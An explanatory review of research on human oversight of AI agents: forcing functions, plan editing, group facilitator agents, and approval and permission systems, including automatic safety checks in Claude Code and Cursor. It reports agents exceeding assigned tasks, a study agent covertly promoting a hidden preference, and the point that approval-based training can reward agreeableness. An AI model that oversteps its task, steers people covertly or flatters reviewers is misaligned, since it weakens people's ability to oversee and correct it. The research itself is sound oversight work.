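An agent can also give the reasoning and leave the person to work out the answer. Bo and colleagues compared this with plain advice, advice followed by a warning to verify it, and advice with coloured highlighting on the words the model was less sure of. These are the results for the reasoning questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

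| Form of advice | Followed advice that was better | Kept own answer when the advice was no better |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a warning | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both made people resist unhelpful advice more often. They also seemed to make people ignore good advice more often, although that effect was not statistically significant on these questions and was clearer in the bean task. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, withholding the answer in that task raised resistance to unhelpful advice from 15% to 43%, but cut the use of helpful advice from 91% to 67%. People also spent much longer on the advice, probably because they had to do the final calculation themselves. Those who thought their own estimate was good enough may have skipped that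 calculation.

The warning was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following helpful and unhelpful advice, and only on the reasoning questions. The experiment made twelve such comparisons, and this one had a p-value of 0.04, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. A permanent reminder under the agent's table to check the figures would probably have little effect on the accountant after the first week.

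A person needs to see enough of the agent's work to find a mistake in it, so withholding part of an answer is not always better than showing all of it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study in which people relied on wrong answers less when shown partial AI solutions than when given no explanation, and less still when shown complete solutions.

### Editing the plan

An agent usually plans a task before carrying it out, and a person who corrects the plan can stop errors before they spread. Editing the plan should also make people more critical of the agent, because it is a little like looking for bugs in a program.

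*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. One group watched the agent plan and act on its own. Another could add, delete, rewrite and split steps in its plan. A third only checked each action as the agent worked, and a fourth could edit the plan and also checked each action. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct, and scored the final plans from 1 to 5.

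The study reports group averages rather than standardised effect sizes. The last four columns show how often the agent completed the task correctly.

| Task | Plan score without editing | Plan score with editing | Agent alone | Editing only | Checking actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
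| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing improved a bad plan in one task but made good plans worse in others. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could perform only one action per step. Some participants split the step, which raised the success rate from zero to about 12%. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from about 92% to 78%. Both changes were statistically significant. Editing also significantly lowered the plan scores for the television repair, flight and trip tasks. Across all six tasks, success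 did not differ significantly between the groups.

Editing made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating. It left people less confident in the plan but no better at judging it. In each group, about half of the judgements were right, which meant trusting a perfect plan or distrusting a flawed one.

#### Why plausible plans are hard to correct

People can repair a plan only if they can see what is wrong with it. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the correct ones. All the plans were clearly laid out and covered most of the request, and He and colleagues suggest this is why people trusted them. Participants who could edit deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step is an easy way to make a plan tidier, but it can remove something the task needs.

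The measure of trust is harsh, however, because He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The imperfect plan for the credit card bill worked 78% of the time when the agent acted alone, so trusting it was reasonable. The correct plan for the trip nearly always failed, because the agent chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are out of date.

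A flaw can be even harder to see when it is an omission. Suppose the pump firm's agent proposes to collect quotes, put the yearly prices in a table and recommend the cheapest supplier that passes the engineer's tests. Every step is sensible, but the plan leaves out delivery, and the buyer could spend ten minutes improving the wording without noticing.

Plans may be easier to correct when they show more of the agent's thinking. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of data analysis in which dividing the work into goals and assumptions that users could edit helped them check and direct it.

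### Answering a question about the evidence

An agent can also ask people about its assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no question to answer.

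People who answered the assumptions question accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that was asked no questions. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions question "reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than these results support.

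In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question cut the odds of an accurate review to less than half of those without a question. But this analysis exactly reverses the original order of the four groups, and it also reverses which tasks people found harder. This may be because the calculation swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate reviews, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question. Until someone resolves this, the experiment can't show whether asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

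Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, although the combination did not significantly improve their reviews. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some to return to the source material or read steps of the plan they had skipped. One person noticed that the AI had assumed access to information that was not in the material. To have this effect at the pump firm, a question should be about something the buyer can find only in the quotes.

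Explanations take less effort from people than questions do, but they don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

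People also relied less on a wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight these inconsistencies. If supplier A writes "all-inclusive" in its covering letter but lists a delivery charge on the second page, the agent should show both passages together instead of choosing one and explaining the choice.

An explanation may help if it makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. The pump firm's agent could ask the accountant "Does this price include delivery?" and link to the second page of the quote, without suggesting an answer. If it linked only to the folder of twelve quotes, the accountant might guess instead of searching through them.

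Some decisions may be too difficult for a forcing step to improve. The same review describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The steps were particularly ineffective for people low in need for cognition. Making people stop and think doesn't help much if they lack the knowledge to judge the answer or don't use the extra time to consider it.

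### Stepping through the work

A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. Of 717 cases in which the final plan was perfect, He and colleagues found that the agent still got 235 wrong. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date. Nobody could have found these mistakes by reading the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

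Participants who stepped through the work saw each action before the agent carried it out. They could let the agent proceed, send feedback or choose the action themselves. This significantly raised the success rate only in the trip task, from about 5% to 23%, by letting people reject an unsuitable itinerary.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people while the agent carries out a plan helps more consistently than having them edit the plan. Their evidence is mostly that involvement during execution did less harm. Success in the alarm and flight tasks fell slightly when people checked the agent's actions, but the differences were not significant. A proposed action may be easier to judge than a plan because it contains details that a person can compare with the request. The buyer may not notice what a plan leaves out, but can see that an email offers to buy 20,000 seals when the firm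 needs 12,000 (illustrative figures).

Stepping through the execution also took more effort, lowered people's confidence in it and did not improve their ability to tell correct results from incorrect ones. People can develop approval fatigue if the agent stops before every small action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic points of friction", where people have to pause only at selected moments.

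People also need to be able to return to the plan after the agent has started. Participants in the experiment couldn't, so those who only checked the agent's actions had no way to add the missing currency transaction, and all of them failed that task. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent complete a simulated run first, so that people can look at the plan and its results together. The pump firm's agent could draft its emails to all the suppliers without sending any, which would show the buyer what "negotiate with the suppliers" means in practice.

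### Choosing a step for the supplier decision

The right forcing step for each of the pump firm's tasks depends on whether the source material is enough to check the agent's answer and whether the firm could undo a mistake. The experiments tested individuals on short tasks, so this guide is a judgement based on their results.

| Type of decision | Forcing step | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine comparison, such as the yearly cost of each quote | Answer one question about the evidence | The accountant opens the linked pages of the two cheapest quotes and writes down what each price includes |
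| Contested judgement, such as whether a longer-lasting seal is worth a higher price | Record a view first, then ask to see the agent's | The buyer, engineer and accountant each write down a choice and their main reason before opening the recommendation |
| Irreversible commitment, such as promising a supplier an order | Step through the action | The buyer takes the quantity and price from the firm's own records and the quote, then compares them with the agent's draft |

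For the routine comparison, the agent should show its table immediately. Hiding it would slow the accountant down and could lead them to redo sums that are already correct. The question should be about what the agent is most likely to miss, in this case the delivery terms. The buyer doesn't need to edit the plan each time, because editing could damage a plan that has worked before.

Nothing in a quote would settle the contested judgement. The engineer may know how often customers return leaking pumps, and the accountant may know that the firm will be short of cash in spring. If they see the agent's recommendation first, they may build their reasons around it and leave these facts out. Writing down a choice first takes a few minutes and gives the three of them something to discuss.

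When an agent drafts an email that would commit the firm to an irreversible purchase, the buyer should look up the figures independently before approving it, because a wrong quantity is easy to miss in a well-written email. This takes more effort than pressing a button, so the firm should reserve it for actions that would be hard to reverse.

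## Keeping every member of the group contributing

A forcing step makes one person think, but the pump firm's three people share an agent, so it also matters which of them think. Suppose the buyer does all the typing, and the agent opens the discussion with "Supplier A looks cheapest." The three then spend the whole meeting on A's price. The engineer remembers that a batch of A's seals once cracked, but doesn't mention it because nobody is talking about quality.

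The buyer has become the agent's only user, the engineer has fallen silent, and one early remark has set the direction for everyone. An agent could also help members contribute, for example by asking the engineer what the quotes leave out. Its effect depends largely on its role. A facilitator organises the discussion without offering answers, while a peer contributes ideas like any other member. A dissenter argues against what the group is about to agree on. A background helper looks things up and otherwise waits until someone asks.

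### A facilitator and a peer in an escape room

In *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent acting as a facilitator with one acting as a peer. They recruited 24 people at a Honda research institute, most of whom worked together, and split them into six groups of four. Each group had 20 minutes for each of three digital escape-room puzzles, one with the facilitator, one with the peer and one without AI. The clues were spread over two screens, so members had to tell each other what they saw.

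The facilitator, Fiona, suggested ways to divide the work, gave time reminders and posted a short summary of the discussion every three minutes. The peer, Ava, announced a "thought" about the puzzle every three minutes and answered typed questions. Ava didn't have the solution. About half of its thoughts connected the right clues, and none revealed the answer.

Groups scored significantly higher with the facilitator than with the peer. But neither agent differed significantly from having no AI (p = 0.07 for both), so the experiment doesn't establish that the facilitator helped or that the peer did harm. The reported averages of 14.5 for the facilitator, 9.3 for no AI and 4.7 for the peer appear to be average ranks among the 18 sessions rather than points out of 15, so the size of the gap in scores is unclear. Participants found the work more demanding with the peer than with the facilitator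 or no AI.

The participants' impressions of the two agents did not match the scores. All six groups felt the facilitator had little effect, and 20 of the 24 participants said they forgot or ignored it as time ran short. They gave the peer much more credit for improving their coordination, although a separate questionnaire found no difference in how well coordinated the groups felt. A team that keeps the agent its members find more helpful could therefore keep the wrong one.

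The peer helped some groups with arithmetic and Morse code, or with a hint when they were stuck, but members used it unevenly. Sixteen people used its chat features at most three times, while five used them six to nine times. Seven said that dealing with the peer made them less involved with the group, and one recalled speaking much less than in the other puzzles. Because people typed their questions, the rest of the group often didn't know what the peer had answered.

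Two groups came to depend on the peer agent, Ava, waiting for its next idea and talking less among themselves. In one of them, a participant turned his attention to Ava because its first idea seemed clever, then lost trust in it when a colleague solved the same puzzle more simply. Another participant admitted trusting Ava completely, even though it gave no reasons. The screen had buttons for asking how Ava had reached an idea and for requesting a variation, but the groups used them only twice in total.

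The facilitator had the most influence at the start. Groups that used it in their first session treated its suggestions almost as rules, and often kept the same way of working in later puzzles. The start of a project may therefore be a good time for an agent to suggest how people could divide the work, though groups could hold on to a suggested answer just as firmly.

In *Towards Supporting Mediators in Human–Agent Collaboration*, Mukhopadhyay and Luther (2026) draw on this experiment to argue that agents should offer help when a group stalls and hold back when people are coordinating well. This fits the interviews, in which nine participants said they valued hints most when they were stuck. But both agents spoke at fixed times, so the experiment didn't test agents that time their help this way.

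### Quiet members and early agreement

Other experiments tested whether a facilitator can draw out people who would otherwise say little. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), a language model prompted group members to take part and summarised what they had said. The least active members became more engaged and the groups shared more information, but the groups did not make better decisions.

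*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that facilitation improved decisions. Groups had to select the right candidate, and 32.6% of those without a facilitator did so. The rate was 56.5% (26 of 46 groups in each condition) whether the facilitator worked with individual members or with the group as a whole. The odds of a correct decision were 2.7 times as high with either kind of facilitation as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.3, so the true benefit could be modest or very large.

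Getting people to speak helps only if they know something relevant and the others use it. If the engineer mentions the cracked seals and the buyer replies "noted" and returns to the price, the engineer's contribution has not improved the decision.

Even after hearing from everyone, a group can agree too quickly, and a dissenter might help. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lee and others in which an agent played devil's advocate in a live group discussion. By challenging the majority's view, the agent reduced groupthink, the tendency to agree for the sake of harmony, and improved the group's decisions.

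*Out of sync* (2026) compared two AI agents in seventeen teams of undergraduates, each of which worked with one of the agents in five weekly sessions. In nine teams, the agent challenged quick agreement and raised perspectives nobody had considered. In the other eight, it tried to include quieter members and acknowledged contributions others had overlooked. Students rated the inclusive agent less helpful than the challenging one in every session.

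The ratings don't show which agent led to better work or more even participation. As with the facilitator in the escape room, people may not notice the benefit of an agent that mainly helps others speak. A student who already talks a lot has little reason to rate it highly.

At the pump firm, an agent acting as dissenter could step in if all three people favour supplier A within two minutes. It should first ask whether anyone sees a reason to prefer B, and offer its own objection only if nobody does. If the agent always provides the objections, the engineer may stop looking for them.

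### How prominent the agent is

Johnson and colleagues' own experiment was about where an agent appears in a discussion and who controls when it speaks. Eighteen pairs of people who already knew each other held video calls with a voice agent called Lisa. They had 12 to 15 minutes for each of three tasks, such as deciding what a school on Mars would need most. Each pair used three layouts:

- **Roundtable:** Lisa sat at the table with the two people. It could raise its hand or speak during a pause, and they had no button to remove it.
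- **Peripheral:** Lisa appeared smaller, at the edge of the screen, and could only raise its hand until someone invited it to the table. Either person could send it back.
- **Breakout:** Lisa was absent from the shared room. Each person could leave to consult it in private.

The researchers gave one person in each pair a flexible starting preference and the other a strong one. Lisa also had a preference, which it promoted without telling the pair.

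People with strong preferences reported less free-riding in the roundtable layout than in the other two. People with flexible preferences reported no significant difference in free-riding, but they found the roundtable more mentally demanding than the peripheral layout. Johnson and colleagues suggest that arriving with a firm view may keep people engaged, which would be another reason to write down a view before the meeting.

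This evidence is weak. It comes from 18 people's reports of their own effort. The reported test statistic (a chi-square of 5.76 with two degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of 0.056, not the 0.046 stated in the paper. A figure caption also contradicts the text about which layouts differed.

The recordings and interviews showed that when the agent was at the table, pairs challenged it together. The person with the strong preference usually disagreed first, and the other then joined in. The agent tended to side with whoever had argued more forcefully, and some people who noticed this softened their own position so that their partner wouldn't feel outnumbered. But people were also polite to the agent: they invited it to speak during lulls and, because their partner was watching, criticised it more gently than they would have in private.

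The peripheral layout let pairs develop some of their own ideas before they invited the agent in. But once they had invited it, most pairs let it stay, even when it visibly annoyed them. Partners had to negotiate with each other to remove it, and one participant gave in, saying, "I don't want her in [but] you can invite her."

Private consultation let people divide up questions and bring back only what was useful, but it also made some of them competitive. In one pair, each person went to a separate room and asked the agent to help defeat the other's argument. People often reported only the advice that supported their own side, and those with strong preferences said they watched for errors less than in the peripheral layout. The agent's influence was also harder to notice, because the agent would praise an idea and then attach its own agenda to it.

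Each layout changed the agent's position, its visibility and the users' control at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also studied pairs, which have no third person who can fall silent while the other two talk.

### How an agent's words spread through a team

An agent can influence a discussion even if people don't trust it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, gave 20 teams (69 people) a 40-minute puzzle and a voice assistant that played recorded messages at set times. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard useless ones, in either a human or a robotic voice.

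After the assistant mentioned part of the puzzle, teams talked about that part more than they otherwise did. They also picked up its vocabulary, and the share of references to the puzzle's main parts that used the assistant's word rose by about 6 percentage points. Teams with an unhelpful assistant resisted its words for the main parts but adopted them for minor ones. Yet 77% of participants did not see the assistant as a member of the team.

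Teams' use of pronouns such as "we" suggests that they felt closest when the assistant was unhelpful and sounded robotic, and least close when it was unhelpful and sounded human. Riedl and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a robotic voice is easier to treat as an outsider. Only five teams heard each version, so these findings are tentative.

In their other experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints using a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to be either warm or formal. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. On average, participants' utterances contained 3.00 words that their own version had shown them and 2.79 words from the other version. The effect was small, about one extra word in every five utterances, but it was still present after participants had stopped using the AI.

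Riedl and colleagues think written instructions would probably have a similar influence. But a team can read an instruction sheet in advance, whereas an agent keeps producing new wording. If the pump firm's agent calls its table "Cheapest suppliers", the three people may keep talking about price. The team could choose the title and column headings themselves, and include a delivery column.

### Google's agent in working teams

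The Google teams that Qadri and colleagues studied had managers, old disagreements and other work to do, unlike laboratory groups. Their agent gave over 11,000 responses across more than 20 teams in five months. Its developers had made it friendly and given it considerable freedom to act unprompted from the start.

People valued some of the agent's nudges. It encouraged two users who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to move to a side thread. It also found a design document that a team leader had missed a month earlier, and the leader then approved the document. One user was glad when the agent privately pointed out that their work had drifted from the team's plan.

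The same kind of nudge could be welcome or irritating. One user appreciated the agent's suggestion to turn a long exchange into a meeting. Another said the agent interrupted lively debates, in which people were just adding points of view, with meeting proposals that somebody then had to decline. The agent could count messages but could not reliably tell whether an argument was productive or stalled.

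It also tagged one team's vice president in 16 software faults, although an executive wouldn't be responsible for fixing them.

People disagreed about whether an agent should manage anyone. One interviewee said that people don't like being "babysat" by an agent, yet wanted it to challenge them as a good project manager would. Another, a manager, could imagine an agent usefully pointing out a manager's bad behaviour when no colleague dared to.

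Comments on people's tone caused the strongest reactions. The agent took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately criticised its language. One user then felt they had to be "super positive all the time", and another suspected that their team had started using the chat less. Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as ones about hiring, to chats without the agent. The agent was meant to improve communication, but it may have led people to say less where the whole team could read it.

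Several users thought an agent should earn the right to take initiative. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Another compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. One team did this by restricting the agent to low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where members could correct mistakes. People were also more patient with the agent when they felt their team had chosen it than when they felt someone had imposed it on them.

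All of this comes from 17 interviews in 11 teams. Qadri and colleagues deliberately recruited people with positive and negative views, so the mix of opinions doesn't show how common each one was. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers did not measure whether quieter members spoke more or less, or whether the teams made better decisions.

### When to speak, to whom, and how to stop it

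*ProACT* (2026) offers a simple scheme for deciding when an agent should speak in a group. The agent stays silent if people are making progress or already fixing the problem. Otherwise, it can ask a focused question about something unclear, point out a missing owner or deadline, describe a conflict neutrally, or remind the group of a forgotten constraint such as a budget. This gives the agent a reason for each interruption, unlike a scheme in which it speaks every three minutes.

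The following rules adapt the evidence to a team like the pump firm's. They are judgements, and no experiment has tested them together.

| Question | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When should it speak? | Help when the group is stuck, and leave a lively debate alone | Interviews alone, from the escape-room and Google studies |
| When should it give its own view? | After each person has given theirs | Recordings and interviews from the layout experiment, and experiments on individuals |
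| Whom should it address? | Invite the person who knows about the open question | Two facilitation experiments, only one of which found better decisions |
| Where should it answer questions about the work? | In the shared chat, or privately with a summary for everyone | Observations and interviews from the escape-room and layout experiments |
| May it comment on someone's tone? | Only if that person has asked for such comments, and then in private | Interviews alone, from the Google study |
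| How much initiative should it have? | Answer requests first, then gain freedom one type of task at a time | Interviews alone, from the Google study |

For example, if the engineer has said nothing about supplier A, the agent could ask the engineer in the shared chat, "Do the test results for A's seals leave anything out?" This is easier to answer than "We haven't heard from you yet", which draws attention to the engineer's silence.

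People also need a way to stop the agent. The Google teams could add the tag "#NoAgent" to keep it from reading a message, document or fault report. They could also limit private messages to people who had agreed to receive them, or remove the agent from a chat. One user still complained that nobody on the team had agreed to private messages. Other members have no control over a setting that only the administrator knows about, so the team should show everyone the options before the agent joins.

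People may also avoid switching an agent off if doing so looks like a criticism of whoever wanted it there. In the layout experiment, people kept an annoying agent partly to avoid a conversation about removing it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an agent could withdraw automatically when people stop engaging with it. Participants in the escape-room study wanted controls such as "pause" and "never speak first".

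At the pump firm, any of the three could pause the agent until the next morning without giving a reason. During the pause, it would offer no ideas or summaries, but would still report any task it could not finish and any check nobody had taken on. If the team hides messages from the agent, someone has to tell it about any decision that affects its work.

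## Setting reviews and approvals that people can carry out

Pausing an agent stops all of its work. When an action needs approval, the agent stops before taking it, shows someone what it is about to do, and goes ahead only if that person agrees. If every action needed approval, the buyer at the pump firm would have to answer a request each time the agent tried to read a quote, enter a price or send an email, and would probably soon be clicking "yes" without looking.

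### Why approving every step fails

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are for harmless commands. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence of carelessness. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request, and the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time.

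Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but not why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was testing an automatic check designed to replace these approval requests.

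Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action if the request leaves out what they need to know. Suppose the pump firm's agent asks to send supplier B a file of requirements. The buyer knows B and expects the email, but the agent built the file from a table that included supplier A's prices. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests like this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs, and each volunteer judged 12 actions, half of which broke a rule the user had set.

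| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

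Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them may have helped further, but with 20 people per design the difference could be due to chance. Context also takes time to read. Someone who answered a hundred requests a day at 33 seconds each would spend almost an hour on them.

Agents can also produce more work than anyone can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who changed a few hundred lines of code a week before adopting agents and between 10,000 and 20,000 afterward.

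Some people respond by switching approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases, requests went through automatically, for instance because users had chosen a mode that allows everything. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

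Approving every step can work better when there are few steps and people have reason to be suspicious. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. A real agent may take hundreds of actions, of which perhaps only one is bad.

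### How supervision can weaken the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They consider this a more basic problem than the number of requests.

They argue that a user who is trying to finish their own task must also authorise the agent's actions, judge whether they are safe and foresee their consequences. The user has to keep track of plans, tools and intermediate results that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Meanwhile, the agent does the routine work through which people would normally practise their skills and stay aware of how the task is going, so they are poorly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less able to take over from a failing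 system as the system does more. Careless approvals may also be used as signs of success when a model is trained.

Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of agents more than the people using them. Developers and employers ask users to check everything but give them few ways to do it. The researchers want developers to treat the needs of the people supervising an agent as seriously as the agent's capabilities.

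This position paper draws on other research and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence of long-term decline comes from older forms of automation, students using chatbots, and blog and forum posts. The paper gives good reasons to expect a decline among people who supervise agents, but doesn't establish how large or fast that decline is.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these would help, but point out that people need attention and skill to use them. To the objection that well-aligned agents will not need supervision, they reply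 that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on people's approval can reward agents for being agreeable. The reply about adaptation is the least convincing, because people do change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, although it is less clear whether they get better at it.

### Asking for fewer and better reviews

Mitchell and colleagues list measures that developers and employers could take, including several on review. They collected these review measures from earlier work and did not test them, though other researchers have partly tested some.

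Teams can specify in advance what the agent may do alone. In another group in Yan's experiment, people chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of the agent's overreach that people blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action. People had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two such actions without affecting the task, but most people chose "ask" for it.

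A limit protects people from bad requests only if it leaves them nothing to decide. For example, "never send one supplier's prices to another" spares a busy buyer the decision that "ask before sharing prices" would require.

Teams can also require agents to get confirmation before consequential actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a method that decides when an agent should pause by weighing the time spent checking against the time needed to find and redo faulty work. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and participants finished 13.5% faster with the pauses. The main experiment didn't test checking after every step, though in an earlier interview one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check each step. The method minimises time, so it doesn't account for damage that redoing the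 work can't repair.

The request should show whether the firm could undo the action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. They also want people to be able to reject an action and the overall approach separately. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since these may only reflect fatigue. Yan, by contrast, suggests that a system could use repeated approvals to propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. The pump firm could combine the two ideas by having someone check a few of the approved actions before accepting such a rule.

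For work that can wait, Mitchell and colleagues propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The accountant could then compare twelve prices side by side instead of approving each as the agent enters it. Batch review suits only work the firm can still correct, and the batch must be small enough to read. Mitchell and colleagues argue for batch review but report no trial results.

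Automatic checks can come before any human review. Mitchell and colleagues have in mind checks that need no judgement, such as whether a column adds up. Anthropic goes further and uses a model to judge whether an action is dangerous. People who approve everything by habit add very little to such a check. In the experiment with paid testers, the model blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

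In the system built by Hossain and colleagues, an automatic check reduced the runs in which one agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120. It also reduced the legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100. Gomes and McPeak of the coding-tool company Cursor report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that their check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It gives the agent the reason, so the agent can often find a safer way without interrupting anyone. About 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. These are Cursor's own figures, and they don't show how many harmful actions got through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

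The person who approves the work should also not benefit from approving it. If the pump firm paid the buyer a bonus for a low unit price, the buyer would have a reason not to look for a delivery charge, so the accountant should check the costs. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to know the subject and employers to stop rewarding sheer volume. They report no trials of these arrangements with agents. A team of three may also have nobody who both knows the subject and has nothing to gain from approving the work.

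### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

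Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but the figures could also reflect less supervision. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

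People interrupt agents for several reasons, not only to correct them. In 32% of interruptions, people provided missing technical context or corrected the agent, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they had received enough help to continue alone.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent responded to difficulty, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments. In Anthropic's analysis, the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

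In separate data on agents that other companies had built with Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. People may have good reasons to supervise individual steps less on long tasks, but an error in a long task can also affect more later steps.

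Anthropic's data don't show that experienced users supervise better, because they don't include how many harmful actions each group let through or whether the interruptions came in time. Anthropic also collected the data before August 2026, when it made its automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans, so the same measurements today would partly reflect that default.

### How developers supervise coding agents

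Usage data show when people step in, but not how they decide that work is good enough. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers about these decisions for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked for the same technology company as the researchers.

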